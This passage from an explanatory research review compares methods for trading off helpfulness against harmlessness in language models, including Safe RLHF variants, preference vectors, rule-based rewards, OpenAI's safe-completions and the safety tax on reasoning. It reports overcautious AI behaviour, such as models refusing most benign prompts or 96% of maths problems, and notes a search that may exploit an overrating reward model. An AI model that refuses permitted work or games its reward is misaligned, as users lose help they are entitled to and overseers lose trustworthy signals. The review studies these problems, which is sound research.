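Mixing answers in this way fills any inward dent in a frontier of average scores, so a model that could learn every possible mixture would have no dents for a weighted sum to miss. Real models are more limited. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the problem in *ParetoHqD* by choosing training examples from Anthropic's dataset according to their weighted scores. The frontier of the original examples had no dent, so they built a subset whose frontier did, and the weighted sum selected nothing from the dent. This shows that the problem can occur but not that it is common.

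The Tchebycheff objective, which Zhong and colleagues also use, can reach such points. It sets an ideal score $z_i$ for each aim and minimises the worst weighted shortfall:

$$\min_\pi \max_i \; w_i\,\big(z_i - J_i(\pi)\big)$$

where $J_i$ is the policy's average score on aim $i$. Take the ideal to be a reward of 3 and a cost of −2. The full answer falls short by 0 and 3, the dull partial answer by 2.5 and 1, and the refusal by 3 and 0. With equal weights, the partial answer has the smallest worst shortfall of the three and wins.

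A method known as Rewarded Soups needs much less compute. It trains one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then averages their parameters in any proportion without further training. But the averaged models have never been trained at an intermediate balance, so, as Zhong and colleagues note, they are not guaranteed to be the best possible at that balance. Zhou and colleagues had already found that averaging gave a worse frontier than their own method. Liu (2025) found in *PEO* that averaging gave smooth control over the balance, but that every averaged model lost some helpfulness or harmlessness compared with the two specialized models.

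**One model for every balance.** Panacea trains a single model that takes the weights as an input. Lee and colleagues wrote the weights into the prompt, whereas Panacea puts them into the model's parameters. It leaves each original weight matrix $W_0$ alone and adds a small trainable update:

$$W = W_0 + U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad \Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k,\; s\,w_1,\; s\,w_2)$$

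The values $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_k$ hold what the model learns regardless of the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. The last two entries are the chosen weights for these aims, multiplied by a learned scale $s$. At each training step, the method draws a random pair of weights, inserts it into every layer and improves the model's combined score for that pair. A user can later set the weights and immediately get a model suited to that balance.

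Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea recovers the whole frontier if the model can reach the best possible combined score for every set of weights and can represent any distribution over responses. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but the first seems demanding, since a model may not reach the best score in practice. In their experiments, Panacea produced better and more evenly spread frontiers than averaging specialists did, on problems with up to ten aims.

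**Preference vectors.** Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train four copies of a model with DPO. One learns to be helpful and one to be harmless, while the other two learn the opposites from the same data with the labels swapped. Subtracting the unhelpful model's parameters from the helpful model's gives a helpfulness vector, and the harmlessness vector comes from the other pair. The researchers then add both to the starting model:

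$$\theta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \eta_{\text{help}}\,\phi_{\text{help}} + \eta_{\text{harmless}}\,\phi_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adjusting the two multipliers changes the balance in seconds. The deliberately bad models were useful. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the harmlessness score was 3.25 with the full vectors and 1.27 with only the changes learned by the two good models.

**Policy extrapolation.** Liu's method starts by averaging two specialists, then pushes the result further in the directions in which training had moved them:

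$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i + \sum_i \phi_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a specialist, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\lambda_i$ and $\phi_i$ are multipliers chosen by search. Unlike averaging, which can only produce models between the specialists, extrapolation can go past them, but moving further in the same direction isn't guaranteed to keep helping.

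### One ranking instead of many balances

Some developers don't need a whole frontier. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, use both kinds of label but settle the balance in advance. They rank safe, helpful answers first, then safe but unhelpful ones, then harmful answers that are little use to anyone, and finally detailed harmful ones. Their method, BFPO, compares two answers and sets a target for how strongly the model should favour the more helpful one:

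| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1.5 |
| Safe | Safe | 1 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 0 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −0.5 |

A negative target teaches the model to favour the less helpful answer. In practice, the researchers shift these values slightly so that the third isn't exactly zero. Training minimises the squared gap between the scaled target and the change in the model's relative preference for the two answers. The researchers prove that this is equivalent to reinforcement learning on a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term.

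BFPO needs only one supervised training run. Zhang and colleagues report that, using a public dataset, it made open-weight models 15% more harmless while preserving their helpfulness. But anyone who wants a different balance has to change the targets and train again.

### How the methods compare

Liang and colleagues compared several of these methods on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o scoring the answers. The last column shows how often each model refused harmless factual questions.

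| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists | 5.81 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.94 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| BFPO | 5.42 | 5.94 | 6.5% |
| Preference vectors | 6.09 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

Preference vectors gave the most helpful model, but it was less harmless than the averaged specialists and Safe RLHF. Compared with those two, it only moved along the curve. GPT-4o rated it both more helpful and more harmless than BFPO's model, but it refused harmless questions more often. BFPO's low harmlessness score is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' claim that it is as safe as methods that need far more human labour. The two papers used different models and data, and each found that its own method gave the best balance.

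The judges also disagreed about harmlessness. Perspective API, a Google service that detects toxic text, rated the preference-vector model's answers less harmful (0.047) than those of the averaged specialists (0.066) or Safe RLHF (0.069), the reverse of GPT-4o's order. Human raters agreed with GPT-4o by a small margin. Preference vectors won 52% of their harmlessness comparisons, Safe RLHF 55% and averaged specialists 59%. On helpfulness, preference vectors led with 78%, compared with 32% for Safe RLHF. The human rankings covered only about 50 questions for each aim.

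Gu and colleagues instead measured whole frontiers, using the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their method first finds the responses in a dataset that no others beat on both scores. It then trains a model for each balance between the two aims, using about 100 of these responses that fit that balance. They scored each frontier by its hypervolume, the area of the plot it dominates, where larger is better. They also counted "collapsed" responses, which repeated a phrase more than three times or had fewer than five words.

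| Method | Hypervolume | Collapsed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged specialists | 0.361 | 31.3% |
| RLHF on weighted sums | 0.378 | 35.4% |
| Zhou and colleagues' version of DPO | 0.507 | 14.0% |
| Target scores written into the prompt | 0.633 | 41.9% |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 0.753 | 7.0% |

The new method's frontier covers about twice the area of the one from weighted RLHF. But the high collapse rates suggest that some of the baselines were poorly trained. Weighted RLHF nearly doubled Llama 2's collapse rate, which was 18.6% before any of this training. The test for collapse is crude, since a long answer can repeat a short phrase for good reasons, but that wouldn't explain such an increase. Zhou and colleagues had found their method about level with weighted RLHF, but here it is well ahead, so the quality of a baseline's training can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

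Compute requirements also affected the comparison. Weighted RLHF took 2,273 GPU-hours for five models, while the new method took 56 for eleven. Compute limited Gu and colleagues to five balances for weighted RLHF and for Zhou and colleagues' method, and a frontier with fewer points tends to cover less area.

### When both aims could improve

A weighted sum can also set one aim back during training, even if it has the right optimum. Suppose a model had only two parameters and the best next steps for the two aims were (4, 0) and (−1, 1). Their average, (1.5, 0.5), would set the second aim back, while a step of (1, 2) would advance both.

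Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, look for steps that improve both aims. Their method, RACO, computes a separate DPO loss for each aim and adjusts the weighted step towards a direction that does better on the aim that would otherwise gain least. It also caps the adjustment so that an aim with a low weight can't dominate the step. They prove that training approaches points where no small step improves both aims. Those points are also stationary points of the ordinary weighted loss, so RACO mainly changes the path training takes rather than the kind of point it approaches. In a model as complicated as an assistant, that change may still lead training to a better point.

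The researchers trained 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Gemma 3 and compared RACO with two weighted-loss methods. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged the responses on both aims but gave priority to harmlessness. At equal weights, RACO won between 47% and 71% of comparisons, depending on the model and the rival method. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of 166 comparisons, or 83 with ties counted as half. At that size, a win rate must be at least 58% to be distinguishable from chance, and fewer than half of the reported win rates are that high.

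The starting model seems to have mattered. When the two aims had equal weight, RACO's average win rate was 61% for base models, which had only basic fine-tuning before this training, and 51% for models already trained as assistants by their developers. The gap was smaller when helpfulness had 80% of the weight. We would expect this pattern if a better method mainly helps models that are still far from the frontier, but two model families are too few to be sure.

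### How much to trust the new frontiers

Most of these studies started with models that had little or no safety training. Liang and colleagues, like Liu, for example, first trained theirs on the general instruction data used to train Alpaca. RACO's tests on finished assistants are an exception, and their results were modest. All the models in these comparisons had at most 8 billion parameters. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, large reward models handled mixed data better than small ones, so separate scores may help larger models less.

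The choice of scorer is a more serious problem. Gu and colleagues used the same reward models to select training data and to score the results. Liu trained on labels from the BeaverTails dataset and tested with the reward and cost models released with it. On Anthropic's prompts, Liu's specialists based on Llama 3 8B reached an average reward of 5.74 for helpfulness and an average cost of −10.66 for harmlessness. The extrapolated model scored 14.58 and −11.44, better than each specialist at its own aim. Extrapolation may have more than doubled what training had achieved, but a reward so far above any trained model's could also mean that the search found answers the reward model overrates. Even on these scores, the method didn't beat Safe RLHF on both aims. With the first LLaMA as the base, Safe RLHF's final model had a lower cost on the same prompts (−15.03 against −12.67), though a much lower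 reward.

Liang and colleagues give the clearest example of how separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can mislead. They built a second set of preference vectors using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the new vectors raised the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 2.47 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93, measured with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. A plot of those two scores would show a better frontier, but the assistant became much less useful because it now refused 69.8% of harmless factual questions, up from 10.1%.

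The new frontiers also still slope, as any frontier with more than one point must. The important difference between frontiers is how much of one aim a developer has to give up to gain in the other. Liu found that raising the weight on one aim usually made the other worse, except near the best settings, where both could improve together. At weights that favoured harmlessness, RACO gained a lot of helpfulness but was slightly less harmless than its rivals.

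*EvoPref* (2026) scored the two aims separately and still found a tradeoff. It used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies models and keeps a diverse set of good ones. Its most helpful models scored above 0.85 for helpfulness and 0.76 for harmlessness, while its most harmless models scored 0.72 for helpfulness and above 0.95 for harmlessness. If separate scoring had removed the conflict, one model would have come close to the best score on both aims.

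## What changes when training rewards safe answers instead of refusals?

Safe RLHF and the methods that followed it change how a developer weighs helpfulness against harm, but a developer can also change what counts as a good response to a risky request. OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. In August 2025, it described a method that rewards the most helpful response its safety policy allows. In a controlled test, the method made a model more helpful at about the same level of safety, though some of the gain came from counting explanations and suggested alternatives as help.

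### Rules for each kind of request

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) described an earlier OpenAI method meant to replace most human safety labels. Human labellers sometimes applied their own standards when instructions were vague. In one experiment, some preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries.

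The method gives each category of request a fixed type of response. Some requests get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Requests about self-harm get a soft refusal, which acknowledges the user's feelings but still declines. The model should answer everything else. A language model checks each response against simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgmental", and estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each is true. The total reward is

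$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from an ordinary helpfulness reward model. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that better responses would outscore worse ones by at least one point. They needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which they used to tune the instructions for the checking model.

They then compared three large models, with members of the team judging the responses without knowing which model wrote them:

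| Training | Responses with no unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules have the highest F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, but any model in the table that does better than another in one column does worse in the other. Compared with human labels, the rules cut over-refusal from 15.3% to 3.0% but raised the share of responses with unsafe content from zero to 2.7%. A developer who gives safety more weight than the F1 score does might still choose the human labels. Varying the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer also produced a clear tradeoff.

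Another of their experiments gives better evidence that safety and helpfulness can improve together. A reward model trained on outdated safety data had produced an overcautious assistant. After they added the rules to that reward model, the new assistant was safer and over-refused 10% less.

### Teaching the model the policy

With rule-based rewards, the model learns the policy only from its scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the model the policy's text directly. A reasoning model receives a risky prompt along with the relevant part of the safety policy, then writes out its reasoning and an answer. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the prompt, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy without being shown it. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that has access to the policy.

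OpenAI used this method for o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and reported a Pareto improvement, with less harmful compliance and less over-refusal. These are some of the figures that OpenAI (2024) gave in o1's system card:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult harmful requests: safe responses | 71.3% | 93.4% | 92.0% |
| Toxic user conversations: safe responses | 94.5% | 97.1% | 98.0% |
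| XSTest: harmless prompts answered | 92.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% |
| Prompts with images: safe responses | 99% | not tested | 96% |
| Prompts with images: harmless ones answered | 48% | not tested | 96% |

On text, o1 did better than GPT-4o on both aims, though its lead on XSTest is only four prompts if OpenAI used all 250 harmless ones. On images, o1 over-refused far less but gave more unsafe responses. GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers, so we can't separate the effect of the policy training from the effect of reasoning in this comparison.

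### From judging requests to judging answers

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) that when a model can only answer or refuse, its choice depends too much on how the request is worded. They gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 two prompts asking for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave a full answer, including a list of components, to the prompt worded like an engineering problem. When the wording hinted slightly more at harm, it replied only that it couldn't help. The full answer could help someone build a bomb, while the refusal gave no help to someone planning a fireworks display.

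Safe-completion training gives the model three ways to respond:

- It answers directly when the request is harmless.
- It gives high-level guidance without operational detail when the policy restricts the content but doesn't forbid it entirely. This is the "safe completion" itself.
- It refuses, with a brief reason and constructive alternatives, when it can't safely help even in part.

GPT-5, which OpenAI trained this way, declined to give numbers for the pyrotechnic circuit. It pointed the user to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers.

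OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required models to refuse any request that sought "advice or instructions" for wrongdoing, or came too close to doing so. The test is now whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a model may give a broad overview of common car-theft methods, but not instructions that a thief could follow. If the user states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

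Training starts much as it does in deliberative alignment, except that the model learns to choose among three types of response instead of two. The main change is in reinforcement learning.

### Multiplying the two scores

Each response to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \times s$$

A response that fully follows the policy has $s = 1$, a severe or definite violation has $s = 0$, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. A response can get a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal well or offering alternatives that serve the user's underlying goals.

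The table compares this reward with one that pays 1 for refusing a disallowed request and 0 for anything else. The scores are invented.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | $h \times s$ | Reward for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full unsafe answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0 |
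| Fuller answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0 |

The reward for refusing gives the model no incentive to improve on "I can't help with that", and it penalises a safe partial answer as much as a dangerous one. The product reward gives the partial answer nearly six times the score of the bare refusal, and gives the dangerous answer zero, however helpful it is. A weighted sum would rank the dangerous answer above the safe partial one if helpfulness had a high enough weight. The product also applies to each response separately, whereas Safe RLHF limits average harm.

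The last row shows a weakness, because the fuller answer breaks the policy slightly but still earns more than the safe partial answer. The order would reverse if the grader scored the violation below about 0.63, or if $s$ were squared before multiplying, which would give 0.44 for the fuller answer and 0.54 for the partial one. The product has no explicit weight like the $\lambda$ in Safe RLHF, but the developer still sets a balance through the scores given to borderline violations.

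Some researchers still give the full reward for a bare refusal of a harmful prompt. *Self-ReSET* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for any safe reply to a harmful prompt and for any safe reply to a harmless prompt that isn't a refusal. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives a high reward for refusing malicious requests and uses a helpfulness judge for benign ones. Both designs discourage over-refusal, but they require someone to label every prompt as harmful or harmless first, even dual-use requests.

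### The controlled comparison

Yuan and colleagues compared two models with the same architecture, pretraining data and general training recipe, similar to those of OpenAI's o4-mini. They gave both the same amount of safety training, but trained one to refuse and the other to give safe answers, called safe-completions. This is much better evidence than a comparison of o3 with GPT-5, because those models also differ in architecture, data and general ability.

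The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, 67% of them about illicit behaviour. Each model answered every prompt four times. A reasoning model judged whether each response was safe under OpenAI's policy and rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious.

The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on the others. Its safe responses averaged slightly higher in helpfulness on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than a point higher on malicious ones.

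A separate test used 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones that only sounded dangerous. The two models were about equally safe, and the safe-completion model scored roughly half a point higher for helpfulness. The test is useful because most high-risk biology questions are dual-use.

On malicious requests for illicit help, however, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe than the refusal-trained one. The researchers think the additional failures were probably less harmful, because they more often graded the safe-completion model's unsafe responses as low or negligible in severity. We would expect this pattern if the product reward sometimes favours a fuller answer with a minor violation, but the researchers don't test that explanation.

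The share of unsafe responses that are severe can also be misleading, because it falls if a model keeps all its severe failures and adds some mild ones, even though the model is no safer. The researchers therefore also measured severity across all responses, safe and unsafe, and again found a shift toward less severe harm.

The production models showed larger differences. GPT-5's reasoning version was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On the biology prompts, 14.7% of its unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from safe-completion training.

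### What counts as help

The largest gain in the controlled comparison was on malicious prompts, where a safe model usually can't do what the user wants. On OpenAI's scale, a bare refusal scores 1, safety education scores 2, and a partial answer or a useful alternative scores 3. A model can therefore gain one or two points without answering any more of the request.

In one of OpenAI's training examples, a user asks whether they could pay for some gum and walk out of a shop with earbuds hidden in their bag. The model declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds. This reply is better than "I can't help with that" and might persuade someone not to steal. But the two replies would score about the same on a scale that measured only how well the model did what the user asked.

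The safe-completion model also had an advantage on the test because its training rewarded this kind of indirect help, while the other model learned mainly when to refuse.

Averaging helpfulness over only the safe responses can also produce a gain. Suppose that on ten prompts, the refusal-trained model gives five full but unsafe answers and five bare refusals that score 1 each. Its average is 1, because the unsafe answers are excluded. If the safe-completion model keeps the refusals but replaces the unsafe answers with safe partial ones that score 3 each, its average is 2. Helpfulness appears to have doubled, but the refusals are no more helpful and five users have received less detail than before. The second model is still better overall because it has stopped giving unsafe answers, which is an improvement in safety.

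These problems affect the malicious prompts most. On benign prompts, the main way to score well is to answer the question, so the small gain there is probably real. On dual-use prompts, safety improved too, and the gain also looks like better behaviour, although some of it may come from offering alternatives or from the averaging. Some of the gain on malicious prompts could also be useful help, because the model that sorted the prompts cautiously labelled some arguably dual-use requests malicious.

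The policy change further complicates the comparison, because high-level information that violated the old policy may count as safe under the new one. Yuan and colleagues don't say which version the refusal-trained model learned. If it learned the old one, some of its lower helpfulness would come from stricter rules rather than from the training method.

### What the human raters add

OpenAI also asked people to compare the two controlled models on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses without seeing the company's policy:

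| Measure | Refusal-trained | Safe-completion |
|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% |

The remaining 17% of helpfulness comparisons were ties. The safe-completion model won 64% of the others, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Reviewers also gave it a third fewer "clearly unsafe" ratings and were much more likely to choose its response as the best balance of helpfulness and safety.

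The difference in safety is small but probably not due to chance. On the full scale from 0 to 3, the averages were 2.51 and 2.57, with standard errors of about 0.01. The standard errors may be underestimated, since several people rated the same response and their ratings are unlikely to be independent. Even if the standard errors were twice as large, the difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error.

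These ratings address two of the problems with the automated scores. Reviewers compared helpfulness on every prompt, including those where a model gave an unsafe answer, so the gain can't come from leaving those answers out. They also judged safety by their own standards, so the result doesn't depend on OpenAI's new policy.

The ratings don't separate direct answers from better refusals, and most people would find a refusal with an explanation more helpful than one without. The published results also combine benign, dual-use and malicious prompts, so they are consistent with the slight loss of safety on malicious requests, which gains on the other prompts could outweigh. A separate measure of direct help, on benign and dual-use prompts only, would show more clearly how much the frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness had moved.

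### Better refusals without new answers

Later work suggests that a developer can make refusals more useful without retraining the model. *PsychoSafe* (2026) provides 8,019 pairs of prompts and model refusals in five areas of risk, based on psychological research into supportive communication. A good refusal in this dataset acknowledges how users feel and directs them to something constructive. Models prompted to follow these principles produced refusals whose quality was 28.1% higher than with a generic prompt, and they maintained their performance on tasks that called for no refusal.

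Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, change a model's internal activations while it writes. They ask a model for two kinds of refusal to the same harmful prompts, one with a reason and an alternative and one with neither. The average difference in activations gives a direction for constructive replies. A second direction comes from comparing harmful prompts that the model refuses with those it obeys. When a new prompt looks like one the model would refuse, the method adds both:

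$$h_i' = h_i + \lambda_{\text{ref}}(i)\, v_{\text{ref}} + \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i)\, v_{\text{alt}}$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation at step $i$ of the response, not a helpfulness score. As the response approaches its maximum length, the push towards refusal falls from its starting strength to zero and the push towards alternatives doubles. The response therefore tends to begin with a refusal and continue with something useful.

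Kwon and colleagues report that versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with 7 to 8 billion parameters replied more constructively to harmful prompts and remained useful on harmless ones. They also measured how often replies that offered an alternative contained unsafe content, since an alternative can itself reveal harmful detail.

If a prompt or a change to activations can turn a bare refusal into a constructive one, some of the gain from safe-completion training may also come from more constructive refusals. Users who need support may value these refusals, but they don't show that the model has become better at judging which information is safe to give.

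Some researchers would still call some safe answers refusals. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which examines how users and mental health professionals interpret refusals, uses the term for both hard refusals and safe-completion replies that redirect the conversation to another topic. By that definition, a model's refusal rate would stay the same even if it replaced every hard refusal with a helpful redirection.

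### Penalising refusals directly

Alibaba's Qwen team ran a similar comparison with a different reward. As the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains, the researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on harmful prompts in two ways. One reward paid 1 if a safety classifier judged both the model's reasoning and its answer safe, and 0 otherwise. The other, a hybrid, used a helpfulness score from a separate reward model, but capped it at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. These are the results when the model answered without reasoning first:

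| Training | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Safety-only reward | 99.7% | 100% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The model trained only for safety learned to refuse nearly everything. If its refusal rate covers all 2,210 prompts, it must have refused at least 64% of the benign ones. The model trained with the hybrid reward was safer than the starting model and refused less often.

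How much the hybrid reward reduced safety depends on the judge. The two trained models scored almost equally safe under WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text, but the hybrid one scored 13 points lower under Qwen3-235B, a much larger language model. By the stricter standard, penalising refusals still reduced safety considerably. Unlike OpenAI's reward, the hybrid reward penalises a refusal even when the request is plainly malicious and the model has nothing safe to offer.

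Other developers have also sought responses that are both useful and safe, though their work does not replicate OpenAI's controlled test. *Oyster-I* (2025) aims to guide vulnerable users towards safe outcomes, on the grounds that many people who ask risky questions need help and mean no harm. *SafeSearch* (2025) trains search assistants with a reward that penalises unsafe answers and increases with the helpfulness of safe ones. Yuan and colleagues note that when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it reported a preference for responses that are both more helpful and within policy.

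### Does the middle option work?

Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested safe completion independently in *OpenSafeIntent*. They wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, and four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt. Their measure of utility, which resembles OpenAI's reward, multiplies helpfulness by a safety score of 0 or 1, so an unsafe response scores 0.

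GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility of the 20 models tested, at 0.56, compared with 0.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an average of 0.42 across all 20. OpenAI's approach may have helped, but GPT-5.4 also wrote the test prompts, and the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.4's average safety was similar to that of Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, but GPT-5.4 more often gave safe responses to all three versions of a task.

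The researchers then sorted the responses to dual-use prompts by type:

| Response to a dual-use prompt | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| High-level answer on the original topic | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the original request | 52.1% |

Uppaal and colleagues found that an answer with no instructions can still reveal how something works or where it is weak. This raises a concern about safe-completions, because high-level guidance is one of the three responses that OpenAI teaches its models to give. The researchers recommend changing the task to a safer one and giving concrete help with that.

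Direct answers were judged unsafe slightly less often than high-level ones, but the table doesn't show that making an answer more general makes it more dangerous. Models choose their own type of response, and they may give high-level answers mainly when a prompt is especially risky, which would explain the difference. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, may also have been stricter than OpenAI's policy, which allows broad overviews of some criminal methods.

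Small changes in wording also remained a problem. When models answered five versions of the same dual-use question, all five responses were safe in 53% of cases and all five were unsafe in 21%. In the other 25%, rewording the question changed whether the response was safe. Yuan and colleagues had criticised o3 for this kind of brittleness, although the average here covers many models that OpenAI didn't train.

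Uppaal and colleagues investigated why models gave unsafe answers by showing each model the prompts it had failed on and asking how it should respond. GPT-5.4 more often recognised that it should limit its answer or refuse, even though it had given unsafe detail the first time. Recognising risk better would not be enough to prevent those failures, because the model also has to leave out the dangerous detail as it writes.

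Safe completion also seems to have transferred poorly to images, at least at first. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) tested models that accept both images and text, and found that the GPT-5 family gave safe completions most often, but only 7.9% of the time on average. The smallest version, GPT-5-Nano, reached 12.9%, but its behaviour was the least stable under small changes to the inputs.

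## Does harmlessness training cost general ability?

Harmlessness training might make a model worse at tasks unrelated to harm, such as solving equations. To test this, researchers measure helpfulness by benchmark scores for knowledge, reasoning and code. They have found losses ranging from almost 40 points to none, depending largely on the training data and on how the training changed the model.

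### The alignment tax

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tested whether making a model behave well reduces its ability, a loss they called an "alignment tax". They began each task with a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with an assistant. The prompt lowered small models' scores, presumably because it confused them, but large models scored about the same with or without it.

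Bai and colleagues measured the effect of RLHF on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and story completion. Small models lost a lot of accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters became more accurate when they saw only the question (zero-shot), but stayed about the same when the prompt also included solved examples (few-shot). This suggests RLHF mainly taught the large models to understand what they were being asked to do.

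RLHF also lowered small models' coding scores and modestly raised large models' scores, although the RLHF data contained almost no code. A prompt with a few code examples helped slightly more than RLHF did.

These results don't isolate the effect of harmlessness training, because the models were also trained to be helpful. Helpfulness training could have raised the scores by more than harmlessness training lowered them. The researchers also noted that they had collected their data with 52-billion-parameter models, so the data may have suited large models better than small ones.

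### The safety tax on reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length can weaken its earlier safety training, so developers often add another round of safety training afterwards. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much ability a model loses in this last step. They trained all the parameters of s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal paired each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contained long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

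| Stage | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The reasoning figure averages two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Huang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

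Training on DirectRefusal left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. But the dataset contains 1,000 examples of thinking briefly and then refusing, and none of solving a problem. Some of the lost accuracy may also reflect over-refusal rather than weaker reasoning, since a benchmark marks a refused problem as wrong. In the experiments on refusal triggers, one safety-trained model refused 96% of mathematics problems.

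Results for two other 32-billion-parameter models also raise doubts about whether making a model safer caused the loss of accuracy. After training on SafeChain, LIMO-32B's accuracy on GPQA fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, yet its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. DeepSeek's model lost only one point on GPQA, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspected that DeepSeek's model lost so little accuracy because SafeChain was written by a related model and resembled its own writing.

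### Changing fewer parameters

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, also trained on DirectRefusal but limited how much the model could change. LoRA, a common way to reduce the cost of training, freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, so $r$ limits how many independent directions the addition can affect, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, $r = 1$ leaves 10,000 numbers to train instead of 25 million.

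With $r = 1$, three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with full training. Their accuracy in mathematics, science and code stayed close to the original, falling slightly on some tests and rising on others.

The researchers also showed in theory how training can damage an ability even when the two aims don't conflict. They analysed a simple linear model in which reasoning and safety depend on separate directions in the input, so one set of weights could do well at both. Full training on safety data still destroys the reasoning ability. The safety data varies a little in the directions that reasoning uses, but this variation never affects the correct response, so the model learns to ignore those directions.

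For LoRA, once $r$ is large enough to learn the safety task, the damage is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\text{rank beyond what safety needs}}{\text{intrinsic dimension of the original ability}}$$

where the intrinsic dimension measures how many directions the ability is spread across. LoRA should therefore work best when safety is a simple change and the ability to be preserved is complex. When the researchers tried it on a small model without reasoning training, it no longer gave a good tradeoff. That fits the theory, although one small model is a weak test.

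### Using the model's own words

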